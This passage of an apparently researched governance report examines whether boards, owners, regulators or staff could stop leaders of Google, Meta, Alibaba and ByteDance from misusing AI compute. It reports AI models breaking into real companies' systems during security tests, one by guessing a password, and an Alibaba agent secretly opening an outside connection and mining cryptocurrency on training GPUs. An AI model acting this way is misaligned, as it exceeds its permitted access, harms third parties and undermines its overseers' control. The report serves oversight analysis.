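The Launch Review forum has the clearest power, because a model needs its approval for release. But an executive who wanted a model only for internal use would not need to release it. A governance function that the framework does not name must approve high-risk internal use, so it could in principle block some projects. None of these published roles includes the power to stop a training run against Pichai's wishes. To stop one, the lab's reviewers would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, or take the matter to a director.

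The AGI Futures Council might give them a way to do that, since it includes both directors and managers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) But the managers could include the people whose conduct was in question.

Google sometimes holds back a model. On September 30, 2026, it announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access, and Kavukcuoglu wrote that such capabilities required a gradual release, according to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. A restricted release leaves Google's staff with abilities that most outsiders lack, but early access lets at least one other institution learn what the model can do.

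### The Gemini intrusions of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, had the model try to retrieve information from fictional companies in a "capture the flag" exercise. Irregular said the model had internet access by mistake, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

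One fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. In the other two cases, the model searched the web, found login details in public records, and used them to enter protected systems. Google said Gemini stopped each time without doing harm. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the sites were part of the test.

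Irregular told the affected AI labs about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google may have known earlier, but neither company has given an earlier date in the news reports. Google made sure the three companies knew, notified the authorities, and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. It confirmed the intrusions publicly only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, on September 18, four months after the test and about seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

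TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google said it had no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended and it did not classify the behavior as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. That is a reasonable argument for treating the intrusions as less alarming than an attack in which a model kept going, but a weaker one for keeping them private, since the model had already entered three systems without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents from Irregular's tests before Google did.

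Irregular and Google were each responsible for part of the delay. It is unclear who at Google made the decision, or whether Pichai and the board knew about the intrusions before September. Adkins was the executive who explained them in public. The case shows how much Google's own judgment determined what the public learned, though nobody has suggested that any Google leader wanted the model to attack real companies. A leader with something to hide would have had a stronger motive for silence and could have given the same explanation.

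### What the Linwei Ding case shows about controls on employees

Google's controls on ordinary employees have failed for long periods, but the company and the police were able to act once they noticed. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers in 2022. US prosecutors said in a 2024 indictment that he took more than 500 files over about a year. He pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

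Ding also worked with technology companies in China while Google employed him. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was abroad. Google became suspicious in December 2023 after it detected further uploads. When it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup, it suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched its records of his activity. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

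Ding stole files and did not divert chips, so the case is weak evidence of how fast Google would notice unauthorized use of compute. A large workload occupies machines that other teams want, which should make it easier to spot than the copying of a few hundred files. The case does show that access restrictions, one of the baseline controls Google relies on against insider misuse, did not stop Ding from copying material for about a year. Google's later investigation succeeded because its security staff could examine his account without his permission. Staff who investigated Pichai would be investigating someone they ultimately report to.

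### Would the parent or the board stop a misuse?

When the suspect is a leader of the AI lab, Google's senior managers are better able to see misuse and stop it than an outside owner would be. These are the first two of the four conditions for a working check. Unlike a cloud company, they can order an examination of the code, the training data and the records of what people asked a model to do. They can also take away a project's chips or replace the head of the lab without waiting for a contract to end.

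Google's managers could see and stop misuse of its compute, but it is less certain that they would want to. Google benefits when its lab advances, so they might excuse a project that looked likely to help the company catch up with its competitors. They would have more reason to stop a lab leader who secretly tried to gain power at Google's expense, because Pichai would be one of the victims. In that case Google is probably a stronger check on its lab than Microsoft is on OpenAI. That advantage disappears if Pichai or one of the founders is responsible for the misuse, because the managers answer to them.

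The board is more independent of Pichai, but it knows less because its committees have to rely mostly on reports from the managers they oversee. Its regular meetings are quarterly. With 2 percent of Google's compute, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a team could complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run described earlier in 54 days, which is short enough to fit between two meetings. The directors could call an extra meeting if someone warned them, so a good channel for warnings may matter more than the schedule.

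Alphabet's board also divides responsibility for compute and AI between committees. The audit committee oversees the reliability and capacity of Alphabet's infrastructure, while the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025, covers legal and operational risks. In 2026 the board opposed a shareholder proposal on its oversight of AI, and shareholders voted the proposal down. Alphabet argued that the full board was already responsible for AI risks and that its directors had the technical knowledge to oversee them.

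On September 29, Pichai signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord under which an independent board committee should receive reports from both an internal control team and outside auditors, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*. If the auditors could examine internal use of models and report to the directors without going through Pichai, the board would be much more likely to detect misuse.

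The board can dismiss Pichai, and has a motive to if his conduct threatens the company. But directors might hesitate if a project were legal and profitable, or if they had only one employee's word against his. They also owe their seats to Page and Brin. L. John Doerr and K. Ram Shriram count as independent directors, but Doerr has served with the founders since 1999 and Shriram since 1998. Long service can make a director more confident about challenging a founder, or make it personally difficult to do so.

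If Page and Brin supported the misuse, the independent directors could still order the company to stop, and the order might work if employees obeyed it before the founders could vote those directors out. The outcome would then depend on whose instructions the data center engineers followed. If the engineers knew what the machines were being used for, they could refuse to run the project or report it to the authorities.

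## Does anyone at Meta hold a veto over its chief executive?

Nobody at Meta can block a decision by Mark Zuckerberg for long. He is both chief executive and board chairman, and he controls about 61 percent of the shareholder votes. That lets him replace the board on his own, whereas Page and Brin have to agree before they can replace Alphabet's.

### Zuckerberg's votes

As at Alphabet, Meta's Class B shares carry ten times as many votes as its Class A shares, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* put his share of the votes at more than 61 percent. An earlier proposal on the same subject, also published by PRI, put his share of the company's economic value at 14 percent.

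His majority is larger at shareholder meetings, because some other shareholders don't vote. Meta (2026) reported that 1.758 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in the annual meeting on May 27, 2026. Together they carried 5.18 billion votes. A recount by corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, attributed 3.42 billion of those votes to Zuckerberg, so his part of the total was

3.42 billion ÷ 5.18 billion ≈ 66%

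If every shareholder at the meeting except Mark Zuckerberg had opposed one of his board candidates, the candidate would still have received almost twice as many votes in favor as against.

The 2026 proposal, like the one at Alphabet, asked for a gradual change to one vote per share. It won 26.5 percent, or at most 1.37 billion votes. The table compares it with three other proposals from the same meeting. The last column shows the lowest support among other shareholders consistent with each result, assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares against every proposal.

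| Proposal | Total support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | at least 78% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | at least 80% |
| Publish results separately for each class of shares | 20.1% | at least 59% |
| Oversight of how Meta uses data for AI | 10.2% | at least 30% |

Supporters of equal voting estimated that they won 84 percent of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control in 2024 and 88 percent in 2025, according to PRI. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg were much less supportive of the proposal on AI data, so equal voting would not necessarily lead to a board that supervises AI more strictly.

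Board elections show the same pattern. The industrialist John Elkann received 82.7 percent of the vote, the lowest share of the twelve directors. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes for Elkann, at least half of the other votes went against Elkann, who still kept his seat.

### What the board can do

The other eleven directors can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, hire lawyers to investigate him, or order Meta's managers to stop a project. But he could then replace the directors and reverse their decisions. He might not have to call a meeting, since Meta says in its annual reports that shareholders can act by written consent as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes.

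The directors' best chance would be to act quickly and publicly, by telling regulators what they had found or asking a court to intervene before Zuckerberg removed them. Either step would require evidence, and as chairman he strongly influences what the board discusses.

An earlier dispute gives some reason to doubt that Meta's directors would confront Zuckerberg. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue nonvoting shares so that he could give away much of his stock and keep control. A committee of outside directors negotiated the terms with him and approved the plan. Shareholders sued, and their court filings quoted text messages in which one committee member, the investor Marc Andreessen, advised Zuckerberg during the negotiations. The lawsuit led the company to drop the plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Andreessen is still on the board.

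Zuckerberg also signed the White House accord that Pichai signed in September, but the members of the board committee that should receive the auditors' reports would still depend on him for their seats.

### The lab and its chips

Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer in June 2025, and Wang took charge of Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). Dina Powell McCormick helps lead a separate team, Meta Compute. She was a Meta director before she joined management, according to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026), so she moved from the board that supervises Zuckerberg to a team that works for him.

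Meta has not explained in its safety framework how it divides chips among the lab, advertising and its apps. It promises only that the chief AI officer will provide enough compute for safety testing. Zuckerberg has authority over all these parts of the company, so he can presumably settle any dispute among them.

In September Zuckerberg said that Meta was directing most of its compute toward serving users rather than advancing its own internal systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Even if Meta keeps to this, the rest is enough for a major private project. For every million H100-equivalents Meta owns, 10 percent could complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run described earlier in 54 days.

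More efficient training would make such a project easier to hide. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta claims its newer methods can match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, a secret attempt to build a model of that quality would take far fewer chips from other teams, and fewer colleagues would have reason to ask where they had gone.

### Meta's safety framework

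Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, contains its rules for catastrophic risks from AI. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Meta applies the rules to models that may exceed its existing ones in these areas, and to any model it develops for deployment and trains using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

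Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards. A "high" rating means deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. A "critical" rating means even continuing to develop it could do so, or that deployment would make possible a catastrophe Meta could not prevent. In cybersecurity, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges. If a model solves at least 75 percent of any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it in the planned form until harder tests are complete.

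| Stage | What Meta requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | a forecast of the model's abilities, compute needs and planned uses | no separate approval to begin |
| During development | repeated tests; safeguards if the risk becomes critical | the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set the rating |
| Internal use | regular risk assessments, with summaries for authorities "as appropriate" | presumably the same two officers, since Meta counts internal use as deployment |
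| Release | safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and a public report | either officer can approve under one passage; another requires the chief AI officer's approval |

Meta's framework gives the chief AI officer the final decision. The director of alignment and risk can object, but works under the chief AI officer. The framework does not mention the chief executive, so Zuckerberg has no formal role under it, but it does not prevent him from overruling either officer. He could also replace an officer who refused to approve a project.

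The chief AI officer would have to stop a model that failed Meta's own tests, but misuse by Zuckerberg might not trigger any of them. The framework has no category for a leader who uses AI to gain power. It also covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and leaves more gradual harms to other safety processes. The long maneuvering for power that Davidson described would not easily fit those limits. Meta does test whether a model can do the work of a senior research engineer, but mainly because AI progress might then be too fast for its safety evaluations to keep up.

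The rules for a critical model could even help a leader who wanted exclusive access. Meta would sensibly restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief with a copy could run the model. But if Zuckerberg kept his own access, he could use a model that most of Meta's employees could not examine. Meta publishes a risk report when it releases a model, so it might not publish one for a model it never released.

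Meta also weakened its rule on when to stop developing a model. The 2025 version required it to stop after a critical rating, but the 2026 version lets development continue with sufficient safeguards. Meta (2026) described the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous," and in some respects it is. It now covers loss of control, names the responsible officers, and counts a model as dangerous if it contributes substantially to a catastrophe, rather than only if it uniquely enables one.

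Employees can report violations anonymously under a procedure that Meta is still developing, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The procedure does not guarantee that a report about Zuckerberg will reach the independent directors.

### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg said in his September post that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Muse is an AI agent that can shop, send email and make payments for its users. (Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April, is a separate product.) He cited the delay as an example of a lab acting responsibly on its own, at a time when other AI leaders were calling for the whole industry to slow down.

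Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta fixed a flaw just before launch that could have let a user reach its sensitive internal databases. The repair shows that Meta was still fixing serious problems, but not that safety was the reason for the earlier delay, since a company might also postpone a product because it works badly.

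Problems continued after the launch. An outside researcher found a flaw that could have exposed users' emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by employees who had received what looked like strangers' bank balances. Meta replied that these were isolated cases and that the agent had made up many of the details, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. Reuters could not determine whether the balances were real. Its journalists did reproduce another complaint, that Muse could read users' Signal messages, working with staff from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and the AI Now Institute, a research organization.

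Even if Zuckerberg's account of the delay is accurate, it shows that he can postpone a product, not that anyone could make him do so. A better test would be a launch that he wanted and the chief AI officer refused.

The complaints about Muse are more encouraging. Employees noticed problems and warned colleagues in internal posts, which reached Reuters. They could do this because many of them used Muse on their own phones, but far fewer would see the problems in a private project.

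### The intrusion in August

On August 5, 2026, Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. According to Meta, the testing firm Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access, and the model then "exploited a security vulnerability" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular, whose tests also led to the Gemini intrusions, confirmed that the cause was the same setup problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. It said the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software.

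The Information, a technology news outlet, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular's statement supports Meta's account of the cause, but Irregular was partly responsible and had its own reputation to protect. The company that Meta's model broke into would be a better source on the damage, but the reports did not identify it.

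Meta learned of the intrusion from Irregular and did not claim to have detected it. The Information reported it first, and Meta confirmed it later the same day, about six weeks before Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions. Journalists had also reported the Gemini intrusions before Google confirmed them. Meta said it would publish a full account once it had all the facts.

Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta contained its models, how it detected unusual behavior, and how it authorized tests with weaker safety measures. Such tests are normal at Meta, which usually tests models before adding safeguards so that it can see the full extent of their abilities. A model can therefore be at its most dangerous during testing, before the two officers have given it a risk rating.

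The senator's letter put public pressure on Zuckerberg, but a single senator can't force him to answer. Nothing suggests that he ordered or wanted the intrusion. The case is evidence about whether Meta notices what its models do, and here Meta depended on an outside firm, Irregular, which could report the problem because it was running the test. Irregular wouldn't see a project that Zuckerberg kept inside Meta.

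### Publishing the weights

If Meta publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable machines can run the model, and Meta cannot withdraw it. Meta's leader therefore loses exclusive use of the model's abilities. Outside researchers can also study the weights for dangerous behavior, though a hidden loyalty might be hard to find.

Meta built its reputation in AI on Llama, a series of models with open weights. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed, withholding the architecture and code, though it hoped to open later versions, according to Quartz (2026). Outside developers gained access to Muse Spark 1.1 through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on Meta's machines, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Meta can cut off that access. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI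 model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

The release of Muse Glimmer reduces an insider's advantage only for that model. Zuckerberg could still keep a stronger one private, or use a model for months before releasing it. Outsiders also lack Meta's data centers. A leader using 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a thousand times the compute of an organization with 100, and could run far more copies of the same model.

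Criminals can also download open weights, so Meta runs extra tests before an open release to find out what a model could do after someone else retrained it. If the model looked too dangerous, Meta would have a good reason to keep it closed. Meta may be least willing to share the abilities most useful for seizing power, such as advanced hacking.

An open release may also get less government scrutiny. In August the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models such as Llama, The Straits Times reported. Officials could examine a model after its release, but the public would already have access to it.

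### The Oversight Board

Meta has given one outside body the power to overrule it. The Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. Under the board's 2019 charter, Meta must carry out its ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. In 2021, the board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but rejected its indefinite length, which Meta then changed to two years.

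Several choices made this independence possible. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and could not simply take the money back. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes. Meta also cannot change the charter unless the trustees and the board agree. Zuckerberg wanted help with decisions that brought him constant criticism, and Meta lost little by giving up control of individual posts.

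Zuckerberg kept control of Meta's content policies. The Oversight Board can recommend changes to them, but Meta can decline. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking program and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized Meta for making these changes hastily but had no power to reverse them.

The Oversight Board's charter gives it no authority over Meta's models or compute. The board can rule on an AI-generated post, but not on whether Meta may train the model that produced it, who may use that model inside the company, or how many chips a project receives. Meta's safety framework doesn't give any outside body these powers either.

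A similar board for compute would need information that the Oversight Board can mostly do without. When Meta removes a post, the person who wrote it usually notices and can appeal, and anyone can later check whether the post is back. But if Zuckerberg used Meta's chips for a private project, no user would know to complain. The board would need its own access to Meta's usage records, and engineers willing to shut the project down when the board told them to.

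## What stands in for an outside owner at Alibaba and ByteDance?

US export controls limit the chips that Alibaba and ByteDance can buy, so both have a reason to rent compute from foreign companies. The Chinese government has also forced the leaders of both companies to back down. A foreign data center owner could notice and stop some training runs, and the government could stop almost any project it knew about. But neither would easily learn what an executive was doing with machines inside China.

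### The Alibaba Partnership

Alibaba owns China's largest cloud company, Alibaba Cloud. It also develops the Qwen family of AI models and designs AI chips through its T-Head unit. Eddie Wu became chief executive of both Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud in September 2023, which gave one person authority over the data centers and the teams that compete for them. As at Google, promises to cloud customers limit how much compute he could quickly divert.

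Alibaba's ordinary shares carry one vote each, and no shareholder has a majority. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of mostly senior managers, has special rights. Under the company's articles of association, it can nominate a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. It can also add directors without a shareholder vote whenever its nominees are in the minority. On a board of ten with four partnership nominees, for example, three more appointments would give it seven of thirteen seats. Shareholders need 95 percent of the votes at a meeting to change these rights.

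The partnership had 17 members in mid-2025, including Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, and Joe Tsai, its chairman. If the partners turned against a chief executive, they could fill the board with people willing to dismiss him. Nobody at Meta has that power over Zuckerberg. But many of the partners work under the chief executive, and they would first have to find out about the misuse. If most of the partners took part in it, outside shareholders would have almost no way to vote them down.

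Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, so its leaders don't have exclusive use of them. But it has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. As of late 2025, neither Alibaba nor ByteDance had published a safety framework comparable to Google's or Meta's, so outsiders could not tell who would have to approve a risky internal use.

### ByteDance's founder

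ByteDance's main AI lab is Seed, and its cloud arm is Volcano Engine. The company has reportedly been developing its own AI chip. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has no executive title or board seat but controls the company through shares with extra votes, according to The Information's organization chart of ByteDance (2025). Liang Rubo is both chief executive and chairman. In March 2025, the other four directors came from outside the company, three of them from investment firms. ByteDance is private, so the public cannot check what rights those investors have if they disagree with Zhang.

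Zhang is closely involved in the company's AI work, though he has no formal post. He was personally overseeing a new model for generating interactive video worlds, coordinating business units and directing compute to the project, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. If the sources are right, the person with the most power over the company's chips holds none of the positions that a safety policy would normally give duties to.

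Zhang has also used his influence to restrain the lab. He reportedly barred researchers from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance accepted slower progress as a result. Researchers who obey the founder's bans may also obey if he asks for private access to a model.

Some researchers would have money at stake if they refused. ByteDance gives its core AI staff "Doubao shares", virtual shares named after its chatbot, and raised their internal price by 30 percent in four months. Some employees can convert up to 25 or 30 percent of their cash salary into these shares, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent*. Employees who hold many of them might hesitate to report something that would damage the business.

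Lenders have less influence over ByteDance than they may gain over SpaceX or Meta. ByteDance discussed spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 and earned roughly $50 billion in profit in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok billionaire Zhang Yiming usurps Ambani as Asia's second-richest person* (2026). That profit could cover about 71 percent of the spending.

### Foreign chips and rented data centers

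The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, to comply with the rules. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its policy and began case-by-case review of applications to sell the stronger H200.

An H20 performs about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100. The training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations described earlier, which would occupy 60,000 H100s for 90 days, would therefore need about

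60,000 ÷ 0.15 = 400,000 H20s

for the same period, even if the larger number of chips caused no loss of efficiency. A Chinese developer can avoid this problem by using better chips abroad. As of early 2026, the US controls applied mainly to the export of chips and did not generally stop a Chinese company from using them remotely in another country, although there were exceptions for some military uses. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

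In November 2025, the press reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies. These companies are outside owners, but as with Hyperion, how much they can see and stop depends on whether they operate the chips or only lease out the building.

The size of these rentals is unclear. Epoch AI leaves rented foreign compute out of its figures for China and thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

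A foreign compute owner might be essential to Alibaba or ByteDance for the largest training runs, whereas SpaceX is only a marginal supplier to Google. If the foreign owner ended the contract, the developer could struggle to find equally good chips at home. But the developer could still run finished models in China on the H20, which is better suited to that than to training because it moves data to and from memory faster than an H100. An executive could train a model abroad for an ordinary purpose, then copy it to China and run it there for a private one, and the foreign owner would see only the training.

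US officials, like the chip makers, learn little about how a buyer uses its chips. An export license can show them only who bought the chips and how many. If the United States banned remote access, Chinese companies could no longer rent chips from foreign owners, and more of their work would move to machines where no outsider can measure it.

### The state's 1 percent stakes

The Chinese government owns "golden shares" in units of both companies. These are small stakes that can carry unusual rights, such as a seat on the board. Funds linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of a ByteDance unit in April 2021 and 1 percent of an Alibaba unit in January 2023, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). Sayari sells software for tracing company ownership.

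The Alibaba stake is in a Guangzhou subsidiary, and the regulator used it to tighten control over a video service and a web browser. The stake gives the state no obvious role at Alibaba Cloud. The ByteDance stake, in Beijing Douyin Information Service, comes with broader rights. That unit appointed Wu Shugang, a former official of the internet regulator, as a director. Its charter gives him a say over business strategy, investment plans and mergers, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay.

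Wu could ask about spending on data centers if the Beijing unit pays for them. But Fortune (2023) found from a chart of ByteDance's structure that the unit is only one part of the company and is tied to the parent by contracts. A say over investment plans also doesn't give him usage records for individual machines. Kuaishou, another Chinese video company with a state shareholder, has said that its shareholder cannot veto business decisions, so the rights attached to such stakes may vary.

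The reason for the ByteDance stake is also disputed. Sayari cites media reports that it was a response to the Trump administration's attempt, starting in 2020, to force a sale of TikTok's US business. But according to a Reuters report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, the two sides agreed on the stake in late 2019 and registered it in 2021. If they did agree in 2019, the original motive was probably something else, such as control over news and video inside China.

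### Which Chinese rules reach internal use?

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but its main rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. The table shows how much of a company's internal activity the most relevant rules cover.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | services offered to the public in mainland China | No; they exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
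| Labeling rules (2025) | AI-generated content that online services provide or distribute | No |
| Ethics review measures (2023) | research in sensitive fields, including some AI | Partly; a company's own committee reviews the work, and outside experts review certain high-risk projects |
| Cybersecurity and data security laws | networks and the handling of data | Yes, but they focus on attacks, leaks and data protection |
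| Criminal law | damage to computer systems, among other offenses | Yes, usually after the damage |

Under the 2023 interim measures, a public chatbot that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment, and its developer must register the algorithm. During an inspection, officials can ask about the training data and how the algorithm works. These requirements would not apply to the same model if only a few people inside the company used it.

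A large model can stay internal for months, because the first stage of training typically takes three to six months and the company then has to refine the model before release. ByteDance was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the company's leaders privately used an early version before release, the rules for public services would not apply to them.

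The ethics rules come closest to covering such a project. They require a second review by outside experts for some kinds of AI research, including work on models that can mobilize public opinion and on highly autonomous systems whose decisions could endanger people's safety. But the review depends on the company to describe its research honestly, and an executive could present a private project as routine product testing.

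### The government as a check on company leaders

Chinese officials can also act without a rule written for AI. In April 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app. Zhang publicly apologized and promised to increase the number of content reviewers to 10,000. In November 2020, financial regulators halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, the financial company Jack Ma controlled, shortly after he criticized them in a speech. Ma then stayed out of public view for about three months. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position in online retail.

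Officials have also intervened in decisions about compute. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to press reports. Officials who can do this can probably also tell these companies to shut down a particular project.

The government therefore has more power to stop misuse than any cloud company, and its position does not depend on the company's leaders. It would also have a strong motive to stop an executive who was using AI to gain political power. The Communist Party does not tolerate rivals, and a private workforce of AI systems that obeyed Zhang or Wu would look like one. Officials might worry much less about an executive who only used the compute to get rich.

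Officials may not know about the project, which is their main weakness as a check. The joke app, Ma's speech and Alibaba's treatment of online merchants were all visible from outside the companies. ByteDance has a Communist Party committee, whose members could pass on what they hear at work. But the secretary Sayari names, Zhang Fuping, was also the company's editor-in-chief, a job concerned with content rather than data centers.

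### The government as a possible misuser

The same powers would let officials misuse the compute themselves. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work. Officials could ask for private access to a model, or for a version with hidden loyalties, and tell the company to keep the request secret. Company leaders would find it hard to refuse, and the courts, which the Communist Party oversees, would be unlikely to protect them.

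Moving the data centers to a separate Chinese company would not solve this problem, because the same officials could give orders to both companies. An owner in another country would be harder to pressure, but the government could tell the developer to switch to its domestic machines, which probably make up most of its compute.

Government officials could disagree about such a project, because the internet regulator, the security services and the ministries that promote industry have different aims. One official might secretly help an executive in return for access to the model, and another might expose them both. Those rivalries offer some protection against a private scheme, but much less against a use of AI that the top leadership has approved.

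Which danger is greater depends on who is more likely to try to misuse AI. Chinese firms may face a stronger outside check than Meta does if the main threat is a company founder acting alone. But if the main threat is a government that wants exclusive use of powerful AI, integration makes its task easier, because one company can supply the model, the engineers and the chips. The government's past interventions are good evidence of its power over both companies, but they concerned content, finance, competition and chip purchases, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with an advanced model.

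### The trainee case at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a trainee on an AI research team, for interfering with model training. He admits stopping another trainee's programs but denies much of what others say about the scale of the interference. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes an internal memo that gives ByteDance's account. 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Tian gave his own. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports on a document in which former colleagues gave a third.

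| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | some time in June and July 2024 | four months | about ten days |
| Work affected | one research project | two projects, including a major video model | one trainee's programs, about five times |
| Motive | unhappy with how the team divided resources | not a focus of the reported account | angry at how the trainee treated others |

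According to the colleagues, the team found the interference by chance on July 30, while investigating a failed training job. Someone noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder. Tian said he quickly lost access to the company's systems after his colleagues caught him.

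The colleagues say the search took so long because large training jobs often fail for innocent reasons, such as a broken chip, bad data, a wrong setting or a mistake in the code. The failures also did not always recur when the team tried to reproduce them. The colleagues also say Tian joined the meetings where they looked for the cause. If so, he could learn what they suspected and perhaps steer them away from it.

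None of the three versions comes from a neutral source. ByteDance wanted to reassure the public that its main products were safe, and dismissed rumors of losses in the tens of millions of dollars as exaggerated. The former colleagues had lost months of work. 凤凰网 confirmed that the three people who signed the document had been trainees at ByteDance, which makes the document more credible but does not prove its details. Tian's account of his motive has also varied. He denied on the podcast that he was competing for compute, but IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* cites a Bloomberg report that he had hoped to free some for other researchers.

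ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), an unusually large claim against an intern (Insurance Journal, 2024). Legal experts thought the sum reflected direct losses such as wasted computing power (TechNode, 2024). The court found a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, but rejected the larger claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance has appealed.

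The colleagues also allege that Tian presented the output of a publicly available model as the result of his own project, which used more than a thousand GPUs. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded when 凤凰网 published its article. If the allegation is true, the people who allocated those GPUs did not know what they were producing.

An engineer at another Beijing company tried to use his employer's compute for an outsider's model. Prosecutors said he deleted 89 terabytes of another team's data to make room for it, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Maintenance staff noticed only after the deletion had been running for 17 hours. He had used an old account to log in to machines that his department was no longer supposed to use. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. Investigators learned of his plan to use the compute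 only after the damage drew attention to him.

### Unauthorized activity by an Alibaba agent

Alibaba researchers reported a case in which an AI agent, rather than an employee, diverted the compute. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how they trained the agent, ROME, which writes and runs code. During training, ROME opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its assigned tasks did not require them.

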